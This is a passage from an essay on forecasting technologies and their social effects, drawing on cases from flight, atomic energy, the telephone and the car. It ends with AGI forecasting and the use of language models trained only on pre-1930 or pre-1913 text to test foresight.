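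The method is only as reliable as the physics and the engineer's judgment of what else might go wrong. Drexler's main example was a molecular machine that builds things by putting reactive molecules exactly where they are needed. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Nobody has built such a machine, but that doesn't settle who was right, because Drexler's claim was about what is possible.

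Exploratory engineering is harder for AGI. An engineer can calculate how fast a future computer might run, but no accepted equation relates a computer's speed to its intelligence the way Tsiolkovsky's equation relates a rocket's fuel to its speed.

### Feasibility from nature

People who could not calculate whether heavier-than-air flight was possible could still see that it was, because birds are heavier than air and fly. In a May 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, Wilbur Wright wrote that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

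In the early 1900s, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against human flight even though birds can fly. If you double a bird's length, width and height, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so a sparrow is poor evidence that a machine can carry a man. Newcomb was wrong about human flight because engineers were not restricted to the muscles and materials of birds. But he was right to ask whether something that works in nature at one size would work at another.

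The human brain plays the same part in arguments about AGI. It is a physical object with general intelligence, so such an object is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, relies on this when he calls the eventual arrival of AGI a rare predictable fact about the future. He also assumes that people keep trying to build it and make progress, however slowly. He considers the conclusion the best bet, not a logical certainty.

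Searle, who ties intelligence to biology, would object to the inference from brains to computers, as Newcomb objected to the inference from birds to aircraft. This objection looks weaker for AGI than for consciousness, because forecasters usually define AGI only by what a system can do.

Yudkowsky also uses the brain to argue about how much computing power a mind needs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a computer chip can do billions of operations a second, one after another. A fast chip can do the work of many slow processors by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. He concludes that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less computing power than the brain uses. This seems plausible, but it concerns the best possible design, and the first AGI might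 need far more.

### When several people invent the same thing

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The technology writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives some famous cases: Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

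If Ogburn and Thomas were right, a forecaster could watch for an invention's preconditions instead of guessing what individual inventors will think of. Kelly (2010) goes further and suggests that if history were replayed, the same inventions would appear in a very similar order. Simultaneous invention is weak evidence for that. Edison and Swan lived in the same century and could draw on the same science, so their example shows that the preconditions for the light bulb existed in 1880, but not that every history would have led to them.

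Ogburn and Thomas's list also can't show how common independent discovery is. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a collection of cases shows only that it is possible. Ogburn and Thomas counted the inventions that several people made but not those that only one person made, and nobody can count the inventions that people could have made but didn't.

The psychologist Dean Simonton tried to get around this by counting how many of the listed inventions had two inventors, how many had three, and so on. He found that the counts roughly fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many chances for it and each is unlikely to succeed. Suppose inventors come up with each feasible idea once on average in a given period. The distribution then implies that 37 per cent of the ideas have no inventor in that period, 37 per cent have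 exactly one, and 26 per cent have two or more. On this model, simultaneous invention is common even though inventors miss more than a third of the feasible ideas.

Some inventions come long after the work they build on. Potter, in another passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, discusses the maser, the microwave device that preceded the laser. Its scientific and technical predecessors had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them. In 1940 nobody could have listed all the maser's preconditions and checked that they were met, because knowing that the list was complete would have required knowing how to make a maser. Ogburn and Thomas themselves thought inventions could not be known in advance.

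### Failures of nerve and of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke gave two reasons why experts wrongly call things impossible. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. In a "failure of imagination", the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a crucial fact that is still undiscovered.

One of his examples of a failure of nerve is a Professor Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that no rocket could reach the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about ten times as much energy to escape the Earth as a gram of nitroglycerine contains. His figures were right, but a rocket doesn't have to carry all its fuel to the Moon. It burns most of the fuel near the Earth, and the energy goes into the much smaller mass that remains. Tsiolkovsky had published the correct calculation 23 years earlier.

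Clarke cites the philosopher Auguste Comte as an example of a failure of imagination. Comte said in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists found that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light, and astronomers could use these patterns to tell what a star is made of.

Clarke also listed "expected" and "unexpected" inventions. People had imagined the expected ones, such as flying machines, submarines, spaceships and robots, long before anyone could make them. The unexpected ones include X-rays, radio, photography, sound recording and transistors. Most of these depended on a phenomenon that earlier people had no concept of, so they are good examples of what MacIntyre meant by radically new.

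The expected list also includes teleportation, invisibility and communication with the dead. People have long imagined all three, but this hasn't made any of them more feasible. A forecaster needs some further reason to think a technology is feasible, such as Tsiolkovsky's equation or Wright's birds.

Whether a technology counts as unexpected also depends on when the forecast is made. Clarke put nuclear energy on the unexpected list, which is fair for a forecaster working before the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, but H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. The two labels for failure also depend on timing, because they are much easier to apply afterwards. People who dismissed perpetual motion machines were right, even though they too refused to follow an inventor's reasoning to its conclusion.

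### The Wright brothers' date

None of these methods can predict when an invention will arrive. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years after that forecast. Wright said the shock had made him avoid predictions ever since.

Wilbur was speaking seven years after the event, at a ceremony in his honour where the audience would have enjoyed a self-deprecating story, so the exact number may not be reliable. In later testimony in a patent case, he said he had predicted that men would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. In both versions he was sure that flight was possible and thought it was decades away.

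Wilbur had good reason to be discouraged in 1901. The brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of many wing shapes and found that the published figures were misleading. Their next glider flew well. His forecast went wrong within months because of measurements he had not yet made. If the man closest to success could be so mistaken, it is not surprising that others were too. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that predicted flying machines would take between one million and ten million years to develop.

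Whether a forecast was right also depends on what counts as flying. According to American Heritage, the longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and the brothers didn't have a practical aeroplane, able to turn and to stay up for half an hour, until October 1905. They didn't fly in public until 1908. Wilbur's 50 years was far too long by any of these dates, but a 1901 prediction of five years could have been right or wrong, depending on the definition.

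### Atomic energy in 1933

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a meeting in Leicester about splitting atoms. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called it a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy, and had said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, firing protons at atoms. When a proton split a lithium atom, the reaction released more than thirty times as much energy as the proton carried. But far fewer than one proton in a million split anything, so the experimenters put in much more energy than they got out.

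Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and was annoyed by it. By his later account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, then one reaction would lead to two, two to four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ reactions, about one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

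Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. In March that year he sent some pages of Wells's novel to the founder of Britain's General Electric Company, with a letter. He wrote that physicists had conclusive arguments that new sources of energy were not possible at present, but "I am not so sure whether they do not miss the point."

Clarke treats Rutherford's remark as a failure of imagination because Rutherford didn't allow for an undiscovered self-sustaining reaction. Szilard, who saw the possibility before almost anyone, had not discovered such a reaction either. He didn't know which element would work, and spent years looking at the wrong ones. By 21 December 1938 he had lost faith in the idea, and he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain it. That same week, chemists in Berlin were reporting the results that physicists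 soon recognised as the splitting of uranium, which was the fact Szilard had been missing.

The date became easier to forecast after that, though not immediately. Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10 per cent. Fermi's team produced one in December 1942. In July 1941 a secret British committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place about a year and a half after that, in July 1945, but the estimate was still much closer than an outsider could have managed.

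### Can anyone forecast the date?

Yudkowsky argues from cases like these that people can sometimes foresee that a new technology will arrive, but almost never get the timing right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He makes the argument in an imaginary conversation, set in 1988, with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast human-level AI for around 2010 in his book *Mind Children*.

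Moravec expected that by 2010 a supercomputer would perform ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain. His forecast of computer speed was excellent, since Yudkowsky says computers reached that speed in 2008. But there was no human-level AI in 2010. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on the computing power available, how well people understand intelligence, and how much computing power they need at a given level of understanding. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph, but he knew almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of even one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast.

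MacIntyre thinks human affairs are also unpredictable because people have not yet made the decisions on which the future depends, because rivals deliberately mislead each other, and because of accidents. All three can bring an invention forward or delay it by years without affecting whether it is possible, so it is harder to predict when something will be invented than whether it can be. For example, the atomic bomb would probably have taken longer if war had not broken out within a year of the discovery of fission.

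The history of AI has several examples in Yudkowsky's favour. After demonstrating machine translation in 1954, researchers claimed that they would solve the problem within three to five years. Machine translation took more than half a century to become really good. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten years for a program to beat the best human players, but it took two.

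But there are counterexamples, all with dates more than two years away. Kurzweil wrote in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003.

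These successes are also a biased sample, because missed deadlines are easier to forget. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about thirty years longer than that. Some supporters of the American campaign against cancer in the early 1970s hoped for a cure by 1976. Nobody seems to have counted how often dated forecasts of new technologies come true in a fair sample, so "almost never" is a plausible impression rather than a measured rate.

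Still, the successful predictions fit Yudkowsky's explanation. Chess programs had ratings that measured how well they played, and these had been rising steadily for years. Kurzweil could therefore extend a graph of what he wanted to predict, whereas Moravec had a graph of computing speed and had to guess how much speed intelligence needs. Kennedy and the genome researchers were predicting the results of their own projects, and they had large budgets and a fair idea of the remaining steps. The British committee of 1941 was in a similar position once physicists had discovered fission.

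Dates can therefore sometimes be foreseen more than two years ahead, but a forecaster needs either a direct measure of progress towards the goal or good knowledge of the work that remains. There are many measures of what AI systems can do, but forecasters disagree about which measure, and what score on it, would count as AGI. The people who know most about the remaining work are inside the companies doing it, and, as MacIntyre would expect, they have reasons not to tell their rivals everything. They may also misjudge how long the work will take as badly as Wilbur Wright did in 1901.

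## Why are a technology's effects harder to foresee than the technology?

In 1891 the telephone engineer John Carty correctly predicted telephones without wires. He also predicted that a worldwide telephone system would join all the people of the earth in one brotherhood and proclaim peace, which it did not do. Both predictions are quoted in Elon University's *1870s*, a page on the early telephone. His record fits Wise's finding that forecasters of that period were less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology.

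A telephone's capabilities depend on physics and engineering, but its effects on society also depend on how millions of people use it, what they pay for it and what else they invent. Researchers have tried to study such effects systematically, notably in a 1937 report for the US government, a 1965 book on railways and space, and a 1983 study of the telephone.

### What people expected of the telephone

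In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, gathered predictions made about the telephone from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, until about the Second World War, and compared them with what happened.

Elon University lists many of the effects he recorded. People expected the telephone to help doctors, police and fire crews, create new kinds of jobs and be useful to journalists, and it did all of this. They also expected it to take business from the post, but the number of items the US mail carried kept growing until 2006. Others besides Carty hoped the telephone would bring world peace.

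Some of the predictions came true even though they seem to contradict each other. The telephone helped both police and criminals. It protected people's privacy because a call could replace an unexpected visit, but reduced it because operators and neighbours on a shared line could listen in. Pool thought the telephone also had opposite effects on cities, letting managers work in downtown towers away from their factories and letting other people move out to the suburbs. Moss (1998), in *Technology and Cities*, similarly argues that telecommunications can both centralise and decentralise economic activity. Someone who predicted either effect could claim to have been right, but a city planner could not have learned from either prediction which effect would be larger.

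Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, report that Pool found the best forecasts came from people who analysed the technology and the market together. Most forecasters did little market analysis. Bell is the best example of someone who did both. In 1878 most telephones connected just two fixed points, such as a factory and its owner's house. That year Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company that cities already had networks of gas and water pipes, and that telephone wires could run in the same way from a central office to every house and shop, with the office connecting any customer to any other. His historical analogy worked because a telephone service, like gas, would need an expensive shared network with a cheap branch to each customer.

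By contrast, the people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were mostly journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or experts in law enforcement.

Following Pool's finding does not guarantee a good forecast. Bell and his colleagues could make their own forecast come true by building the network, which a journalist could not do, and other people who knew both the technology and the business got it wrong. In 1875 Bell's rival Elisha Gray wrote that the "talking telegraph" had no commercial value at present, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, said in 1878 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His point about the price of labour was sensible, and Britain did adopt the telephone more slowly. But he gave too little weight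 to what messengers could not do, such as let two people in different places have a conversation.

Book and Frontani applied Pool's approach to 244 predictions about the internet, mostly from the American press between 1993 and 1995. They also mention a study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to predict correctly whether a technology would succeed. If that result is typical, only a fairly unusual kind of market knowledge helps with such predictions.

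Stories about foolish forecasters need checking too. Elon University warns that a much-quoted Western Union report calling the telephone "hardly more than a toy" may be apocryphal. The same page says President Rutherford Hayes asked in 1876 who would ever want to use one, but Hayes did not become president until 1877.

### A government list from 1937

In the summer of 1937 President Roosevelt took *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word report, on a weekend cruise down the Potomac. Time's *Whither Technology?* reported that a government subcommittee had produced it under William Ogburn, the sociologist who had earlier listed simultaneous inventions. Ogburn's group wanted the government to prepare for the social effects of new technology before they arrived.

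They looked for inventions that already existed but were not yet widespread, and asked what would happen once those inventions spread. They estimated that about 30 years pass on average between an invention's early origins and its social effects. If so, a government that watches new inventions should have plenty of warning.

The group picked thirteen inventions that might soon be widely used. On a generous reading, nine of them were: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, television, facsimile transmission and the car trailer. The other four were prefabricated houses, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil). These have found uses, but none became as common in America as the group seems to have hoped. Nine out of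 thirteen is a good result, but it was easier to achieve than it looks because nobody had to guess whether the inventions were possible.

Ogburn's group did its best work on effects when it asked whether the mechanical cotton picker would send the South's surplus farm workers into northern and western cities. Manufacturers began selling successful pickers in the 1940s, and about five million black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. Economic historians disagree about how many of them the machine pushed out and how many left for better wages. Even so, the group had identified who would be affected and where they might go, because it knew how many people picked cotton by hand and that the region had little other work for them.

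Their best-known omissions are nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers. Omitting nuclear energy was excusable, since chemists had not yet split uranium. But Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and first ran one two months before the report's date. Forecasting from existing inventions still requires someone to judge which of the many matter.

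The 30-year average was also a poor guide to individual cases. Penicillin was saving large numbers of soldiers about 15 years after Fleming's paper, and the atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. War sped up both. Unless the intervals are fairly similar, a government can learn little from their average about how much warning it will get of the next invention.

### The railway as a guide to space

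*The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy* (1965) took a different approach, studying one technology's history to anticipate another's effects. Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, edited the book, which came out of a NASA-funded project at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on the social consequences of space exploration.

Mazlish and his contributors divided up the study of the railway's effects on nineteenth-century America. Different scholars covered its technology, economics, politics, influence on business management and place in the American imagination. Each was supposed to work out what the railway had done and under what conditions, then consider whether anything similar might hold for space.

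Two conclusions about railways are especially useful to a forecaster. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the railway had mattered less to American growth than people assumed. He compared the cost of moving goods in 1890 by rail with the cost by canal, river and wagon, and put the saving at no more than a few per cent of national income. The business historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury found that railways had a large effect on how companies were managed, which few people in 1830 would have thought to look for. Trains running in both directions on a single track would collide unless someone coordinated them over long distances. After a fatal collision in Massachusetts in 1841, the Western Railroad set up regional divisions with clear lines of authority, and railways went on to develop much of the managerial hierarchy that other large companies later copied.

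Mazlish also concluded, more generally, that a major technology works together with many other changes, helps some places while harming others, and has effects that vary with its stage of development and the country that adopts it. These lessons are plausible but too general for NASA to have learned from them what to expect.

Mazlish presented the analogy as a source of ideas to investigate, not as proof. The two cases obviously differed, since railways sold transport to paying customers, while governments paid for space flight largely for defence and prestige. The comparison was also difficult because historians disagreed about what railways had done. If Fogel was right, earlier writers had greatly overestimated the economic effects of railways despite having decades of records. Pool met the same problem with the telephone, and American Heritage quotes him as concluding that "Post-diction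 is almost as hard as prediction".

The railway was arguably the wrong precedent for the space programme. It moved people and goods, but the space programme has affected daily life mainly through satellites that send and receive information for broadcasting, weather forecasts and navigation. The telegraph would have been a closer match. Clarke had foreseen communications satellites without needing a historical analogy.

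### Where the uncertainty comes from

A new technology's uses depend on other inventions, some of which do not exist yet. For example, many people in the late nineteenth century expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home, and for a while it did. In Budapest, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in 1893 that eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, and its evening programmes included theatre and concerts. The forecasters were right about what people wanted, but they did not foresee that radio would later provide it without a wire to each house.

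A technology's use can also be hard to foresee when it depends on another invention that does not exist yet. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, a summary of the economist Nathan Rosenberg's views, lists the laser among the inventions whose impact early witnesses often misjudged. Lawyers at Bell Laboratories were at first reluctant to patent it because light had never been important in telephone communication. Optical fibre that could carry light over long distances did not exist until 1970. Lasers and fibre together now carry most of the world's long-distance calls and internet traffic.

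Forecasters also struggle to predict what people will do with a machine that works. The reporter Kate Field predicted in 1878 that two people hundreds of miles apart would see each other as they talked. AT&T began selling such a service, the Picturephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month, but only a few hundred customers ever signed up. People may have found it too expensive, seen no use for it until their friends had one, or not wanted to be seen. Video calls became common once they cost almost nothing on devices that people already owned, so price was probably a large part of the reason. But a forecaster in 1970 would have found it hard to tell whether people would want the service later.

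The same technology can have different effects under different laws and institutions, so its effects can't be predicted from the technology alone. Broadband Breakfast, a trade news site, reports the legal historian Christopher Beauchamp's finding that Bell's lawyers, not Bell, devised the broad theory that came to define his patent rights. They used it to fight off hundreds of competing claims. Western Union settled and left the telephone business, so one company dominated the early American telephone. In Britain, a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a kind of telegraph, which put it under the Post Office's monopoly.

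Finally, people react to a technology's first effects, sometimes in ways that cancel them. Faster transport would shorten the journey to work if everyone stayed where they were, but many people move further out, where houses are cheaper, and travel for about as long as before. A forecaster who ignores these moves will misjudge both the length of the journey and the size of the city. People can also react to the forecast itself. If Ogburn's warning about cotton workers had led the government to create jobs for them in the South, the migration might have been smaller and the warning would have looked mistaken.

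### From the car to the town council

The car's effects on American local politics show how these uncertainties accumulate. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to predict those effects when the country had about 8,000 cars, nearly all owned by the rich.

To predict how cars would change cities, a forecaster in 1900 first had to foresee that ordinary families would own them. Engineers could see that cars would improve, but widespread ownership depended on the price. Ford's Model T cost about $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by 1925, thanks to the moving assembly line, which no carmaker used in 1900.

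The move to the suburbs was easier to foresee. Trains and electric trams were already spreading cities out, and the effect of faster vehicles follows from simple geometry. If people will travel for up to an hour, a walker at 4 miles an hour can live anywhere in an area of about 50 square miles around the centre. A driver at 20 miles an hour can choose from about 1,250 square miles, 25 times as much land. H. G. Wells reasoned in much this way in *Anticipations*, and expected that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

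A forecaster in 1900 could not have worked out from geometry who would live in the suburbs. From 1934 the American government insured long mortgages with small down payments, which made it much cheaper for many white families to buy new suburban houses. Its rules steered these loans away from black neighbourhoods. The policy came out of the Depression and American racial politics, so the forecaster could not have derived it from the car. Even a very good forecaster would probably have begun to lose track of the car's effects at this point.

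Shopping moved next, because families with cars and refrigerators could buy a week's food at once, and shops needed more parking than city centres could offer. In 1956 the architect Victor Gruen opened Southdale, the first enclosed, air-conditioned shopping mall, in a suburb of Minneapolis. He had wanted it to be the centre of a community, with housing and schools around it, and he later hated what developers had done with the idea. The forecaster in 1900 would have lacked both the household refrigerator and modern air conditioning, and might easily have expected shops to deliver to the suburbs instead.

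A forecaster in 1900 who followed the chain of effects as far as local politics would have been guessing. Shops that left the city took tax revenue with them. Many suburbs became or remained separate towns, with their own schools and rules about who could build what. After California voters capped property taxes in 1978, towns there began competing for shopping centres because they could keep a share of the sales tax. A forecaster extending the obvious trend in 1900 would have predicted huge unified cities instead, because American cities had been absorbing their suburbs for decades and New York had merged with Brooklyn and other neighbours in 1898.

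Suppose the forecaster had a 70 per cent chance of getting each of these five steps right, given that the earlier ones were right. The chance of getting all five right would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because 70 per cent seems generous for the last two steps. The calculation does not apply to every distant effect, because several routes can lead to the same result. Suburbs would probably have grown without the Model T, since trams were already taking people there.

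### Effects that people did foresee

People can sometimes predict an effect very well when it follows directly from a technology's power or cost. The atomic bomb is the clearest case. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), it was the first technical description of nuclear weapons and their implications to reach senior officials in Britain or America.

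The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* estimated that a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and that its blast would probably cover the centre of a big city. Such an estimate can be made from the energy released by each atom. Splitting one atom of uranium-235 releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so splitting them all would release about 8 × 10¹³ joules, the energy of nearly 20,000 tons of TNT. A real bomb splits only part of its uranium, but even a small part is enough to wreck a city centre. Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but they were right about the destruction because each atom releases so much energy that their conclusion could hold despite a large error elsewhere.

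They also discussed some of the military consequences, writing that no effective shelters would be available on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. This argument for deterrence also took little reasoning, because if nobody can defend against a weapon, the main thing left is to discourage its use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) calls the memorandum remarkably prescient.

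Frisch and Peierls were less successful at predicting what a government would choose to do. They thought the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. The Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo* (2022) counts this as a mistake about the Allies' willingness to use such a weapon. That is a little harsh, because Frisch and Peierls wrote only "may", and the United States dropped the bombs, although with Britain's consent. Still, physics let them predict that civilians would die, but not whether that would stop a government from using the bomb.

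Later forecasts about nuclear weapons were also more accurate about the technology than about its effects. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine countries have them. Building a bomb became easier, as he expected, but many governments that could have built one decided not to. Some had protection from an ally, and most signed a treaty that fears like Kennedy's had helped bring about.

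The historian Jill Lepore has reviewed a 1968 collection of forecasts for 2018. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes her judgment that most of the machines the contributors expected did arrive, but had consequences "wildly different" from those they anticipated. One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, foresaw people sending pictures and text and operating computers from a distance, but admitted, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess". Another contributor, Pool, did forecast an effect, and he based it on a fall in cost, which can support a forecast in the same way as a calculation of energy. He expected that by 2018 storing information in a computer would be cheaper than storing it on paper, and inferred that tax, census and social security records would all be in computers, where a researcher could combine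 them. He left open whether the law would allow this, and countries have since answered that question differently.

### What carries over to AGI

Some effects of AGI may follow from its costs and computing needs in this way. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Forecasters who know how much computing power exists and how much each copy needs can calculate how many copies could work at once. They can also infer that employers will have a strong reason to use AGI for tasks it does for much less than a worker's wage.

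The effects of AGI are much harder to foresee than AGI itself. Employment would depend on what people bought with the money they saved, which jobs the law reserved for humans, and whether patients or parents wanted to deal with a person. A forecast that AGI will cause mass unemployment, and that this will bring down governments, depends on several steps of cause and effect, as did the car's effect on the town council. So does a forecast that AGI will make everyone rich and therefore peaceful, which is close to what Carty expected of the telephone.

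The main difference between AGI and earlier technologies is that AGI might itself make choices and invent things. People made the decisions that shaped the effects of earlier technologies, such as where to build shopping malls once there were cars, and forecasters knew something about people. Wells could assume that many Londoners would want a garden because many already did. If AGI systems act on their own, they will make some of the choices that determine their effects, and there is no historical record of how such systems behave. They might also produce the complementary inventions themselves, including ones that forecasters cannot list because nobody has thought of them yet. If they do this much faster than people would, Ogburn's 30 years of warning could shrink a great deal.

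This extra uncertainty may turn out to be small. If AGI systems reliably do what their users ask, forecasters will again mainly need to predict what people will want. Even an independent system could be predictable in one respect. As Yudkowsky has pointed out, someone watching a much stronger chess player can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. This works because the observer knows the player is trying to win. Forecasters could reason the same way about an independent AGI only if they knew its goals, and developers currently have no reliable way to check what those will be.

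## Can language models trained only on old text measure foresight?

Vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen year, may offer a way to avoid hindsight bias. If a model is trained on nothing written after 1930, researchers can ask it about the 1940s as if that decade had not happened yet. They can also ask it thousands of questions and repeat the test with a larger model.

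So far, researchers have mostly measured the probability these models assign to descriptions of later events, rather than asking the models for forecasts.

### How to measure surprise

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that do come next gives the probability of the whole text. The text's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, in bits, so each extra bit means the text was half as probable. Long texts have more surprisal than short ones just because they are long, so researchers divide by length:

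bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ number of bytes in the text

In English, a byte is roughly one letter, space or punctuation mark, so "Men fly." is eight bytes long. Suppose a model gives "Men" a probability of 1/16, then "fly" 1/128, then the full stop 1/2. The whole text has a probability of 1/4,096, so its surprisal is 12 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte. A model that had read more about aeroplanes might give "fly" a probability of 1/8, which would lower the surprisal to 8 bits, or 1 bit per byte.

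In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) applied this measure to their model talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a cutoff at the end of 1930. They averaged the bits per byte for each decade across nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisal rose after 1930, an increase most pronounced in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

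This is roughly what you would expect if text from 1930 contains some information about the next two or three decades and very little about anything later, so that 1970 and 2000 are equally hard to predict from it. But Levine and colleagues call the test an early attempt, and the same curve has less interesting explanations.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise with a different model and list of events. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's library. The researchers scored it on descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. On the same list, talkie averaged 1.14 before its own cutoff and 1.61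 after it. For a 50-byte description, talkie's gap is about 23 bits, so a later event's description is about ten million times less probable under the model than an earlier one's.

Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the same three centuries, so the later descriptions are not simply harder for every model. But Luo and colleagues designed the test to check that the cutoffs had worked, not to measure foresight. Each text they scored ended with the year of the event, and "1964" is itself improbable to a model trained on books from before 1913. Surprisal also began to rise shortly before the cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for decades, so a corpus that ends in 1913 contains little about 1910.

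### Improbable words and improbable events

A description of an event can be improbable because of its wording even if the event was easy to foresee. Someone in 1930 might have been certain that a man would one day orbit the Earth, but could not have guessed that his name would be Yuri Gagarin or that newspapers would call him a cosmonaut.

The effect of vocabulary alone can be large. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared how well they predicted words from that period and later words in matched sentences. For his largest model, the later words were about 3.1 bits per byte harder to predict. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. His figure isn't directly comparable with the gaps of about 0.4 or 0.5 for talkie and TypewriterLM, which are averages over whole descriptions of events. But it suggests that a few new words per description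 could account for much of the rise.

*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026), which inspired talkie's test, found raw probabilities misleading. Duderstadt and Helm trained a model on dated American English from 1990 to 2019 and had it fill the gap in "President ___ made a speech today" for different years. Its most probable answer was Obama in every year. To correct this, they took the four likeliest names, treated them as equally probable at the start, and measured how strongly each name indicated the year in question. The corrected answers matched each president's term. This correction can't be used for years after a vintage model's training text ends, because it needs a model that has been trained on text from those years. But comparing a few alternatives on equal terms is a good idea for forecasting too.

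A more basic difficulty is that a language model estimates what people write, and people seldom write down what everyone expects. A newspaper is unlikely to report that the sun rose this morning, even though the event was certain, while "War breaks out in Europe" is a fairly probable headline in any decade, including peaceful ones. Testing a model only on events that happened can't show whether it distinguishes what will happen from what won't. If talkie gave the same surprisal to a description of a war that never took place, its low surprisal for a real one would not show foresight.

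### How much do the models know about their own past?

A model's knowledge of the past is worth checking before its foresight. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models to explain events and say what year each happened. They used 1,744 events for which a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could answer the questions correctly, and the same model marked the vintage models' answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and correct information beyond what the question supplied. The relaxed standard required only the additional information.

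| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, version with the most instruction data | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned version | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

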